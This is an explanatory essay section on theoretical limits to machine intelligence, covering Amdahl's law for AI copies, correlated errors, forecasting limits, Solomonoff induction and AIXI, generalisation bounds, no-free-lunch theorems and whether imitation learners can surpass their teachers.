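### What copying cannot speed up

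Thirty thousand workers do not finish a job thirty thousand times sooner, because some steps have to wait for others. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described the consequence for parallel computing. If a fraction s of the work is sequential and N processors share the rest equally, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If 10 per cent of a research project must be done sequentially, ten copies of an AI would finish it 5.3 times as fast as one copy, a hundred copies 9.2 times as fast, and a million copies just under ten times as fast. No number of copies could exceed a tenfold speedup, because the sequential part would still take just as long.

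Amdahl's law limits human organisations too, so it damages the copying argument less than it first appears to. Thirty thousand experts on that project would also work only about ten times as fast as one expert. To finish in a tenth of their time, as the strict definition requires, a machine has to be about a hundred times as fast as a single expert. A hundred copies work about 9.2 times as fast as one, so they would meet this requirement if each thought eleven times as fast as a person (9.2 × 11 ≈ 101). Under Amdahl's law, the argument depends much more on the speed of each copy than on the number of copies, because faster thinking also shortens the sequential steps, which extra copies cannot do.

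A machine that thinks faster than people would still have to wait for a cell culture to grow. If such waiting takes up more than a tenth of a human team's schedule, faster thinking alone can't cut the schedule to a tenth. The machine would also have to find a way to run fewer experiments.

People can also be the slow step. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a person working with AI agents on a task of many small decisions, some too novel for the agents to make. In this model, human effort either grows in proportion to the size of the task or stays constant, with no gradual transition between the two. Liang derives this from assumptions rather than observations of real teams, but it fits Amdahl's reasoning. A company that keeps people in charge of every novel decision will soon stop gaining from additional agents. A superintelligence would make those decisions itself, so the model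 describes a limit on working with today's systems more than on what machines can become.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Groups of people are useful partly because their members make different mistakes. If 101 advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if the advisers are exact copies who always answer alike, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single adviser.

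Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because they'd have different instructions and see different material, and because language models choose their words partly at random. For numerical estimates there is a simple formula. If the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ, the average of N estimates is as accurate as the average of

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

independent ones. This is Amdahl's formula again, with ρ in place of s. At a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth no more than ten independent advisers.

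Human experts are not independent either, since they read the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. Researchers would have to measure, task by task, whether copies are worse. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical language models can gain from working together. They observe that successful human groups seem to depend on specialisation as well as on sharing out the work. Developers could train the copies on different things or combine unrelated models, but this would make it harder to pool experience.

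Shared errors do the most harm where nobody can check the answer. In mathematics, a million copies can try a million approaches while a proof checker rejects the failures, so only one copy needs to succeed. They would still fail if a shared blind spot kept all of them from finding a proof, but not merely because most of them were wrong. Copying therefore makes a stronger case for superhuman work in mathematics and software than in fields such as political strategy, where the copies could confidently agree on the same mistake.

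### How far ahead anyone can see

Some things would stay out of reach of even a perfect reasoner. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measurement grow exponentially. Suppose they double every two days. An initial error δ₀ reaches the size Δ, at which the forecast becomes useless, after

T = 2 × log₂(Δ/δ₀) days.

If forecast errors double every two days, an initial error of a quarter of a degree grows to eight degrees in ten days. If meteorologists consider a forecast useless at that point, they can predict the weather ten days ahead. Instruments a thousand times more precise would add about 20 days, and instruments a million times more precise would add about 40. Each additional day requires multiplying the precision by the same factor, and cleverer analysis of the same measurements can't recover information that nobody collected.

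The atmosphere may be even harder to predict. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who discovered this kind of sensitivity in weather models, argued in 1969 that errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storms. Each improvement in measurement then extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error adds two days, the next adds one, the next half a day and so on, the total gain never exceeds four days, however good the instruments get. The real numbers are different and still uncertain, but there may be a limit to how far ahead any intelligence can forecast the weather.

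The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, quoted in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), concludes from such cases that uncertainty builds up until further computation no longer helps. He argues that this places "a fundamental limit on our ability to make intelligent decisions". The paper accepts this limit but denies that people are close to it. Its best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest on political events. The strongest participants, known as superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. Few of them had special knowledge of the subjects. If people differ this much, ordinary human judgement can't be near the limit, at least for questions of that kind.

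The limit on how accurately anyone can predict events may be low for those further in the future. The same paper reports the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Those events may have been unpredictable, in which case a superintelligence would do no better.

Limits on prediction would rarely stop a superintelligence from outperforming people, who face the same uncertainty. They would also matter less to a system that can keep measuring and correcting. A ship's captain can cross an ocean with a good forecast for the next few days and the ability to change course, without knowing next month's weather. Genewein and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the known limits, from Landauer's to those on prediction, whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. The answer depends on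 whether a cure requires forecasting everything a body will do for decades, or only noticing damage early enough to repair it.

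## The ideal general learner: Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The laws of physics allow machines much more powerful than the brain, but they don't show what program those machines should run. Some theorists have approached that question by assuming unlimited computing power and working out what the best possible learner would do. Ray Solomonoff published a general method of prediction in 1964, and in 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that chooses actions, which he named AIXI.

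### Measuring simplicity

Any finite list of observations fits infinitely many rules. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But as Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and then gives 58. The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner that treats all possible rules as equally likely can never beat chance on cases it has not seen. To do better, it has to prefer some rules before it sees any data, as people do when they choose the simpler rule and answer 10.

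Kolmogorov complexity makes "simpler" precise. The complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed universal computer U:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. Most strings can't be compressed much, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Among strings of any given length, fewer than one in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

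The computer U is the reference machine, and somebody has to choose it. If a different machine needs an extra q bits of program to imitate U, then the complexity of any string is at most q bits higher on that machine than on U. This makes little difference for a long string, but it is very important in one of the objections below.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's method treats every program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. The starting probability of a string x is

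M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

The term 2^(−|p|) is the chance of producing p by tossing a coin for each of its bits, so a 20-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. The method calculates the probability that the bit a comes after x by dividing M(xa), the total weight of the programs that continue x with a, by M(x). When the true bit arrives, every program that printed a different bit drops out of the sum.

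If a fixed rule generates the sequence, a learner that always predicts the bit with more weight behind it makes a limited number of mistakes. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The shortest correct program is never eliminated, and its weight is 2^(−K), where K is its length in bits. Since the total weight starts at no more than 1, it can halve at most K times. If the rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends.

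Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for environments that involve chance. Let μ be the true probabilities, and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that computes them. At each step, take the difference between the probability that M gives to a 1 and the true probability, and square it. Rathmanner and Hutter present the theorem in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). Apart from a small constant that depends on the reference machine, the expected total of these squared errors over the whole infinite future satisfies

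Σ E[(M(1 | past) − μ(1 | past))²] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 / 2.

The proof uses the fact that μ is one of the hypotheses, with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), so M(x) is never less than 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x). Taking logarithms shows that the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of a predictor that knew μ from the start by at most K(μ) bits. A standard inequality then converts this bound on excess loss into a bound on squared error.

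For an environment that a 1,000-bit program can describe, the expected total squared error is at most 1,000 × 0.693 / 2 ≈ 347. A probability that is wrong by 0.1 adds 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of errors at least that large is at most about 34,700, though we can't tell from the theorem when they will occur.

Unlike the guarantees that Landgrebe and Smith criticise, this one does not require new cases to come from the same distribution as old ones. It covers the two coins in a bag, although that process is non-ergodic, because a short program describes it. It also covers a world whose rules change, if a program can describe how they change. However, the theorem requires K(μ) to be small compared with the amount of data. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to describe human affairs, but if it took 10¹⁵, the learner could go on making errors for longer than anyone would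 wait.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, adds that the assumption that the world is computable is hard to evaluate. A version of the result doesn't need this assumption. On any sequence, the total loss of a mixture exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most a fixed number of bits, which for Solomonoff's weights is about the length of that predictor's program. So if Solomonoff's method predicts badly, so does every computable predictor whose program isn't enormously long.

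### From prediction to action

AIXI chooses actions as well as predicting. At each step it acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. An environment ν is any program that gives the probability of each observation and reward after everything that has happened so far. AIXI combines them all into one mixture,

ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν,

and shifts weight towards the environments that predicted its experience best. It then takes the action

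a = argmax Q(h, a),

where Q(h, a) is the highest total future reward it can expect from taking action a after the history h, if ξ gives the probabilities. Later rewards usually count for less, to keep the total finite.

Planning ahead matters because good outcomes can require steps that bring less reward at first. Legg and Hutter describe an agent at the foot of a playground slide. Resting there gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives sixteen times the reward that resting would give at that moment. An agent that looks only one step ahead rests for ever, while AIXI climbs. AIXI also needs no separate rule for exploring, because it tries something unfamiliar when the expected value of what it may learn exceeds the reward it expects to give up.

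Legg and Hutter use the same weights to define the intelligence of any agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation would score higher. Legg and Hutter do not know how people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

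AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine someone who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note in the first twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who answers "Yes". Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might answer "No" and survive, even though "Yes" was the intelligent answer.

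Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about specialised systems. A large neural network may outperform AIXI on a given set of benchmarks, but if AIXI gets the same training data, it must eventually do better as the set widens towards all computable tasks.

This definition doesn't refer to people, and its scale extends beyond their level. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) note that no computable agent can match AIXI's score, at least where future rewards never stop counting, but prove that computable agents can come as close to it as one likes. If people are computable systems, as the argument from the brain supposes, then even the best human organisation scores below AIXI, and some computer program would score higher than that organisation.

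This is a very weak existence proof. The program is a table of what AIXI would do in its first k steps, and no general method can fill in the table. The program's margin over people might also be tiny, and the score covers every computable environment rather than the tasks people care about.

### Incomputability and speed

No computer can run AIXI, or even Solomonoff's predictor. Computing M exactly requires knowing which programs will print another bit, and Turing's halting result rules out a general method for determining that.

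No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg reconstructs an argument for this that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because this procedure generates it, yet the predictor never learns to predict it. A computer can produce estimates that eventually converge on the predictions of Solomonoff's method, but it cannot determine how close they are at any point.

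If human brains are computable, Putnam's argument applies to them too, so it gives people no advantage over machines. The sequence that defeats a predictor is also unusual, because producing it involves running that predictor. The result changes if the functions to be learned have limited running time. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no algorithm can identify every computable function from examples of its inputs and outputs. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) proves that an algorithm can do this for functions computable in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The learner settles on the right function after finitely many mistakes, but there is no set limit on how long this takes.

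Hutter also described a computable version of his agent, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per decision. The work for one decision grows as t × 2ˡ. There are 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ programs of 200 bits, the length of 25 characters of text, and Lloyd's ultimate one-kilogram computer would need about 94 years to perform one operation on each.

AIXItl is therefore useless as a design, but only because it examines every program. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a version that runs on ordinary computers. They replaced the set of all programs with a restricted family of models that predict from the most recent observations, and sampled possible futures instead of examining them all. Their agent learnt simple games from scratch, including tic-tac-toe and a reduced Pac-Man. It was faster because it lacked the universality that makes AIXI interesting,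 and AIXI's guarantees do not cover it.

### The choice of reference machine

The most damaging objection comes from Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Leike. They show that a bad reference machine can ruin the agent.

Pick any computable way of behaving, however foolish, and call it π. Now imagine an environment that is exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π, and pays no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell". They construct a reference machine on which that environment has a short program and so a large weight:

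ξ′ = ½ (hell environment) + (ε/2) ξ

While the agent follows π, the two parts of the mixture make the same predictions, so no experience can shift weight from one to the other. The reward the agent expects from departing from π stays below ε. If π earns more than ε, AIXI follows π forever.

Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and the policy π gets every third bit right. With ε = 0.01, AIXI will earn an average of one third per bit, although tossing a coin would earn one half.

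The rigged machine differs little from an ordinary one by the usual standard. With ε = 0.01, it needs only about seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. Those bits add about 2.4 to the limit on a predictor's total squared error, which is trivial. They can cripple an agent, though, because an agent learns only the results of the actions it takes, while a predictor sees the correct answer at every step, whatever it predicted.

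The choice of machine can skew the measure of intelligence in the same way. With one machine, AIXI scores close to zero while other agents score close to 1. With another, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter also prove that every agent has this property, because for any two agents, some environment rewards exactly the choices of the first and punishes those of the second. So no agent dominates another across all computable environments. To compare agents without depending on the weights given to environments, we need a narrower set of tasks, such as the intellectual tasks people care about, and the definition of superintelligence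 already provides one.

One response is to look for a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to rank machines by how easily they imitate each other. The attempt failed because the probabilities it required do not exist.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) offers a better one. It gives the reference machine access to everything the learner already has, which it calls the learner's information vantage point. The complexity of a text is then the length of the shortest pointer to it. *Hamlet* is long, but someone who owns a copy can pick it out with the words "Text of Hamlet". The paper proves that a rival can beat Solomonoff's predictor with this machine only to the extent that the rival's code contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks. Small programs cannot create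 such information, so a rival wins by a wide margin only if its programmer, in effect, already knew part of the answer.

This largely answers the charge of arbitrariness for prediction. Their theorem does not cover action, so an agent with this prior could still be stuck in a dogma. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) addresses this by forcing the agent to explore. The agent's average performance converges to the best possible whichever reference machine is used, but it has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by entering a trap, after which nothing it does can improve its reward. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard for general agents would be.

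### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is incomputable, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains AIXI. It cannot represent the computer it runs on as an object that someone might damage or improve, and it cannot represent a second AIXI as a rival or partner.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to a universal agent that is part of its environment. Genewein and colleagues credit the paper with addressing both problems, because its class of environments can include other universal agents. Without such an extension, AIXI's optimality proofs do not apply to any machine that people could build, because every such machine is part of the world it acts on. This gap in the theory is no reason to think that embedded machines cannot learn, since people and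 present-day AI systems already learn while being part of the world.

### Pretraining as compression

Hardly anyone tries to build AIXI, but developers spend enormous sums on reducing prediction loss, the quantity that Solomonoff's theorem bounds. Loss also measures compression. The loss on each token, in bits, is about the space a good code needs to store it, so the total loss on a text is about the size of the compressed file.

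*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) tested this on texts that included news articles published after the models were released. The standard compression program zstd needed 2.47 bits per byte of news. Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 600 million parameters, needed 0.80, and a version with 14 billion parameters needed 0.60. On *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote in a language of his own, the larger model still needed 1.87.

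These figures leave out the size of the model, which is needed to decompress the file. When Greene included the parameters of even the smaller model, one megabyte of news took 4,801 bits per byte. He estimates that the model would compress better than zstd only on about 2.9 gigabytes or more of similar text.

The sender can avoid sending the parameters if both sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender compresses a first batch of text using the network's poor predictions, the receiver unpacks it, and both train on it in the same way, so their networks are still identical for the next batch. The total length of the message is the sum of all the losses during training, plus a short program. A network that learns from less data is therefore a better compressor, because its losses add up to a shorter message. Solomonoff's predictor keeps the same sum within K(μ) bits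 of the best possible.

Genewein and colleagues draw on this to argue that pretraining a huge model on internet text approximates universal compression with limited resources. They add that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes such an agent, which predicts the total reward that will follow each action without an explicit model of the environment. Developers would add search and planning, as they partly do with today's agents. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

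Some experiments bear on whether networks behave like this. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), whose work Ebtekar and colleagues summarise, trained a network on the output of random programs run for a limited time. With its parameters then fixed, the network could approximate Solomonoff induction on new sequences by using what it had seen of each one so far. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data can't fully explain this, because many functions fit the same data and disagree elsewhere. The network must already have been biased towards suitable programs.

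In an experiment that Sterkenburg discusses, Mingard and colleagues (2025) tested for that bias by setting a network's parameters at random and recording which yes-or-no function it computed. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its complexity, which they estimated with a common compression algorithm. Solomonoff's weights fall with complexity in the same way. But the experiment used small networks and simple functions, and Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the bias extends to short programs in general.

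Sterkenburg doubts that it means much to say a predictor "approximates Solomonoff induction". For any computable predictor, however bad, one can choose a reference machine and a limit on computation that make it count as an approximation. No such approximation can learn every computable pattern, the one property that made Solomonoff induction special. Sterkenburg thinks researchers should instead ask which assumptions a particular network makes and where those assumptions hold.

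## Learning theory: why finite data can be enough

Solomonoff's predictor would learn any computable pattern, but no computer can run it. Learning theory is about learners that computers can run. Its central question is how many examples a learner needs before a rule that fits them is likely to be right about new cases.

The usual framework comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who in 1984 defined "probably approximately correct" learning. An unknown rule sorts inputs into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. The learner receives m correctly labelled examples, each drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution, and picks a rule from a set H of candidates. The chosen rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a new input from the same distribution. This error should be at most ε ("approximately") with probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"), where δ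 allows for an unrepresentative sample.

### How many examples a rule needs

Suppose H is finite and contains the true rule, and the learner picks any candidate that fits all m examples. A candidate with an error above ε gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all m right with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that *any* bad candidate fits all the examples is therefore at most |H| e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of candidates. This is no more than δ if

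m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, so ln |H| is about 694. For an error of at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, the learner needs (694 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 70,000 examples.

The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula. Inputs of 300 bits have more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe, and 70,000 examples are still enough. Allowing programs to be one bit longer doubles the number of candidates but adds only 69 examples. Raising the confidence from 99 to 99.9999 per cent adds only about 900, but cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many examples.

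The guarantee no longer holds if new cases come from a different distribution, as Landgrebe and Smith expect them to in human life. It also depends on the learner finding a candidate that fits the data, which may take impossibly long for some sets of candidates.

If the set of candidates is infinite, the formula needs another measure of the set's size. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) uses the standard one, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs to which the candidates can give every possible combination of labels. A finite VC dimension replaces ln |H| in the formula, up to a constant factor. The set of all programs has an infinite VC dimension, because a program can contain a table with any labels. No fixed number of examples is therefore enough to learn every program, but a learner that prefers short programs can still succeed if it gets more examples when the true program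 is longer.

### Why enormous networks can generalise

The finite-class bound is useless for a large language model. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 1.6 × 10¹³ possible settings, so ln |H| is about 1.1 × 10¹³. Suppose it is trained on 20 trillion tokens in thousand-token documents. Tokens in the same document depend on one another, so only the 20 billion documents count as independent examples. Even if the model fits them all perfectly, the bound guarantees only an error below 1.1 × 10¹³ / (2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 550, or 55,000 per cent.

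A more careful count of the settings would not help much. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, discusses a 2016 experiment in which image-recognition networks learnt random labels perfectly, which they could only have done by memorising them. Networks of the same kind did well on new images when trained on the true labels. The set of candidates was the same in both cases, so its size can't explain the difference.

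Wilson argues that a bound known for decades does explain it. Before seeing any data, give each candidate h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where R̂(h) is its error rate on the n examples and R(h) its expected error rate on new ones. The square root appears because this version does not require any candidate to fit perfectly.

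One suitable weight is 2^(−C), where C is the number of bits in a compressed file of the model, in a format fixed in advance. The formula then depends on the length of the file and not on the parameter count. There are few short files, so it is unlikely that any of them fits a large set of examples by luck. If a model compresses to one megabyte and has trained on a billion independent examples, its error on new cases is almost certainly at most about 5 percentage points above its error on the examples. A network that has memorised a billion random labels needs a file about as long as the list of labels, and for such a file the formula guarantees nothing better than guessing.

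It is hard to compress a real language model far enough. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first guarantees for language models that were better than random guessing, but only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count single tokens as examples, although tokens are not independent. This gave them 1.2 trillion examples and let them use good models. After rounding the parameters of LLaMA 2, a family of open models, to two bits each, they could guarantee that the 70-billion-parameter version's top guess for the next token would be wrong at most 58 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for random guessing.

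The version with 7 billion parameters got a better guarantee, 47.5 per cent, because the larger model's longer file weakens its guarantee. By the formula above, file length adds about 20 percentage points for the larger model and 6 for the smaller. The guarantees also cover only new continuations of passages in the data, not passages on new subjects.

Larger models predict new text better, so a theory that gives them worse guarantees is incomplete. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that improves with model size if the training data grow in proportion to the parameters. The bound is still loose. In a typical case, the loss on training text is about 2 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), and the bound allows the loss on new text to be 1.8 nats higher.

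*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a much shorter description of a trained model. A "student" model generates candidate training texts using a random-number generator that the receiver of the description can copy. A "teacher" model, which trains on real data, selects which candidate the student learns from, and the description records only these selections. Each selection takes few bits when the student already generates text much like the teacher's. The receiver uses the selections to repeat the student's training and get the same model. At equal loss, larger models had shorter descriptions, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. This supports the view that large networks learn simpler functions than their size suggests. Strictly, the guarantee applies to the student, not to a model trained on the real data in the ordinary way.

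Compressibility also correlates with generalisation in practice. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) added up the extra bits a network needs to encode its training labels while it is still learning, compared with the finished network. On two standard sets of small images, this total had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. They also note that researchers still dispute whether simplicity explains the success of very large networks. The bounds don't settle that dispute, because researchers can measure a network's compressibility only after training it. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks lean more strongly towards compressible solutions.

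### The no-free-lunch theorems

A learner that prefers simple rules will do badly if the true rules are complicated. The no-free-lunch theorems make this precise, and a small case is enough to prove the main one.

Take inputs of three bits, of which there are eight, and let a rule label each input 0 or 1. The learner sees the labels of five inputs and has to predict the other three. Eight rules agree with what it has seen, one for each way of labelling the remaining inputs. Whatever the learner predicts, one of these rules makes all three predictions right, three rules make two right, three make one right, and one makes none right. The average over the eight rules is

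(3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 0) / 8 = 1.5.

Every learner therefore averages 1.5 out of 3, the same as tossing a coin. The same counting argument applies to inputs of any length.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from such theorems that there is no "distribution-independent notion" of general learning, so any claim that a learner is general assumes something about which tasks it will meet. This is correct, but it is no argument against superintelligence, which only has to outperform people at intellectual tasks that arise in this world. The theorems also apply to brains, which learn well nonetheless. Ebtekar and colleagues add that experience and evolution can't create a preference for some rules from nothing, because without such a preference already in place, the past is no guide to the future.

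The average of 1.5 depends on treating all rules as equally likely. Suppose instead that the true rule either copies one of the three bits or reverses it. There are six such rules, and any two of them agree on at most four inputs, so five examples are always enough to identify the true one. A learner that knows the rule is one of these six therefore gets all three remaining labels right.

The real world seems to have structure of this kind. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out that if all sets of labels are equally likely, almost all of them are incompressible. They prove that no model does appreciably better than chance on incompressible labels once the data are large compared with the model. But they also used trained networks to compress the labels of many real data sets, which would be practically impossible if the labels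 were random.

Data from different subjects also seem to have similar structure. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on topics such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged the numbers as if they were pixels, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The tables have no spatial layout, but the trained networks could still be compressed enough to give useful guarantees about their performance on new rows. A preference for simple rules therefore helped on data very different from the images the networks were designed for.

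A general learner could also be a collection of specialised ones. Suppose it tries a million methods and keeps the one that does best on 10,000 examples it had set aside. That method's true error is almost certainly no more than about 3 percentage points above its measured error. This margin depends on the number of methods only through its logarithm, as it did with the number of rules, although running all the methods could take a great deal of computation.

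### A suitable network exists

People sometimes argue that neural networks can learn any skill because they can represent any function. The mathematics behind this is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in early versions in 1989. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let σ be any continuous function that is not a polynomial. Then for every tolerance ε > 0 there are a number k and parameters aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ such that, for every input x in the set,

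| f(x) − Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ cᵢ σ(aᵢ · x + bᵢ) | < ε.

The sum describes a simple network with k units, each of which takes a weighted total of the inputs, applies σ and passes on the result.

The theorem only removes the objection that networks cannot represent intelligent behaviour. It puts no useful limit on k, which may be astronomically large, and it does not show that training will find the right parameters. Polynomials can approximate continuous functions equally well if their degree may grow, and nobody takes this as evidence that fitting polynomials will produce intelligence.

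Landgrebe and Smith object that it removes even less than that, because it assumes a fixed function while human circumstances keep changing. But a fixed function can take the recent past as part of its input and so respond differently as circumstances change. This doesn't show that anyone can learn such a function from the available data.

### Can an imitator surpass the people it learns from?

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict what people wrote, so one might naturally conclude that the model can at best match them.

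The main argument against this is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers with their prime factors, such as "8,633 = 89 × 97". The author only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. Similarly, the researchers behind a scientific paper learnt the result by running the experiment, while the model has to predict it from the description of the method. Reducing the loss can therefore require skills that the writers didn't have or need.

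This shows that human text sets no fixed limit on a model's skill, but not that training will produce the higher skills. For example, no fast method is known for factoring the product of two very large primes, so a model would probably predict the factors badly. Even a model that has higher skills may not display them, because a perfect predictor of human text makes mistakes as often as people do. If asked to continue an amateur's chess game, it should play like an amateur.

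*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) investigated this difficulty with chess. The paper proved that if a model exactly copies a mixture of players, each equally likely to have supplied any given move, its expected result is the average of theirs, so it can't exceed the best player's. The model may do better if it always chooses the move it gives the highest probability. This amounts to a vote among the players, so blunders that only a few of them would make are outvoted.

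To test this, they trained networks of 50 million parameters on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, without providing a board or the rules. The players in the training games were rated up to 1,000 for one network, 1,300 for another and 1,500 for a third. The researchers then rated each network from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths. They varied the "temperature", which is 1 when the network chooses moves with the probabilities it has learnt and close to 0 when it nearly always takes the most probable move.

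At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500, well above every player they had learnt from. The network with a cap of 1,500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players make more similar moves, so voting corrects less, and they found less variety in that group's moves. Most of the improvement came from a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes blunders. Zhang and colleagues stress that the experiment is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

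Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect denoising and describe two others. They trained a small language model on the writings of simulated experts about an invented world. When 100 experts each had only 20 per cent of the facts right, but made different mistakes, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. The second effect, selection, can help when most people share a misconception and voting fails. If experts write more than others about what they know, the better answer appears more often and the model can still do well. The third effect, generalisation, occurs when a model combines facts that no single expert knew together, such as who wrote a book and where that writer was born.

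Denoising can't take a model beyond the consensus of its sources. Selection could make it as good as a specialist in every field at once, which no person is, but a research field already contains specialists in all its branches. Only generalisation could yield something that nobody in the field knew, and combining two facts is much simpler than devising a new theory. The mathematical proofs of 2026 go beyond anything in the training text, but we can't infer from them how far imitation alone can take a model, because the strongest models also learn by reinforcement from their own attempts.

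### Which tasks give enough information

Zhao argues that the task limits what a machine can learn more than the size of the model does. The limit depends on how the task shows whether an answer is right, and Zhao distinguishes five levels of this feedback.

| Level | Feedback | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none: rival hypotheses lead to identical observations | a measure that gaming has made worthless |
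| 1 | adversarial: the target moves in response to the learner | rankings that people try to game |
| 2 | noisy: each observation is unreliable, but many together are informative | recognising images |
| 3 | one-sided: evidence can refute an answer but never confirm it | testing a program |
| 4 | direct: a checker settles every answer | formal proofs |

Computer code is unusually favourable for learning. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the machine, rejects invalid code and often identifies the faulty line. Tests show whether the program does what it should. Zhao contrasts this with a single reward at the end of a long series of actions, where the learner must work out which action caused a failure.

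Information about how an answer was computed can also help. Papazov and Flammarion prove that Gold's barrier to learning every computable function disappears if the learner sees inputs, outputs and a rough upper limit on the number of steps each calculation took. Worked solutions in textbooks give much more information than that.

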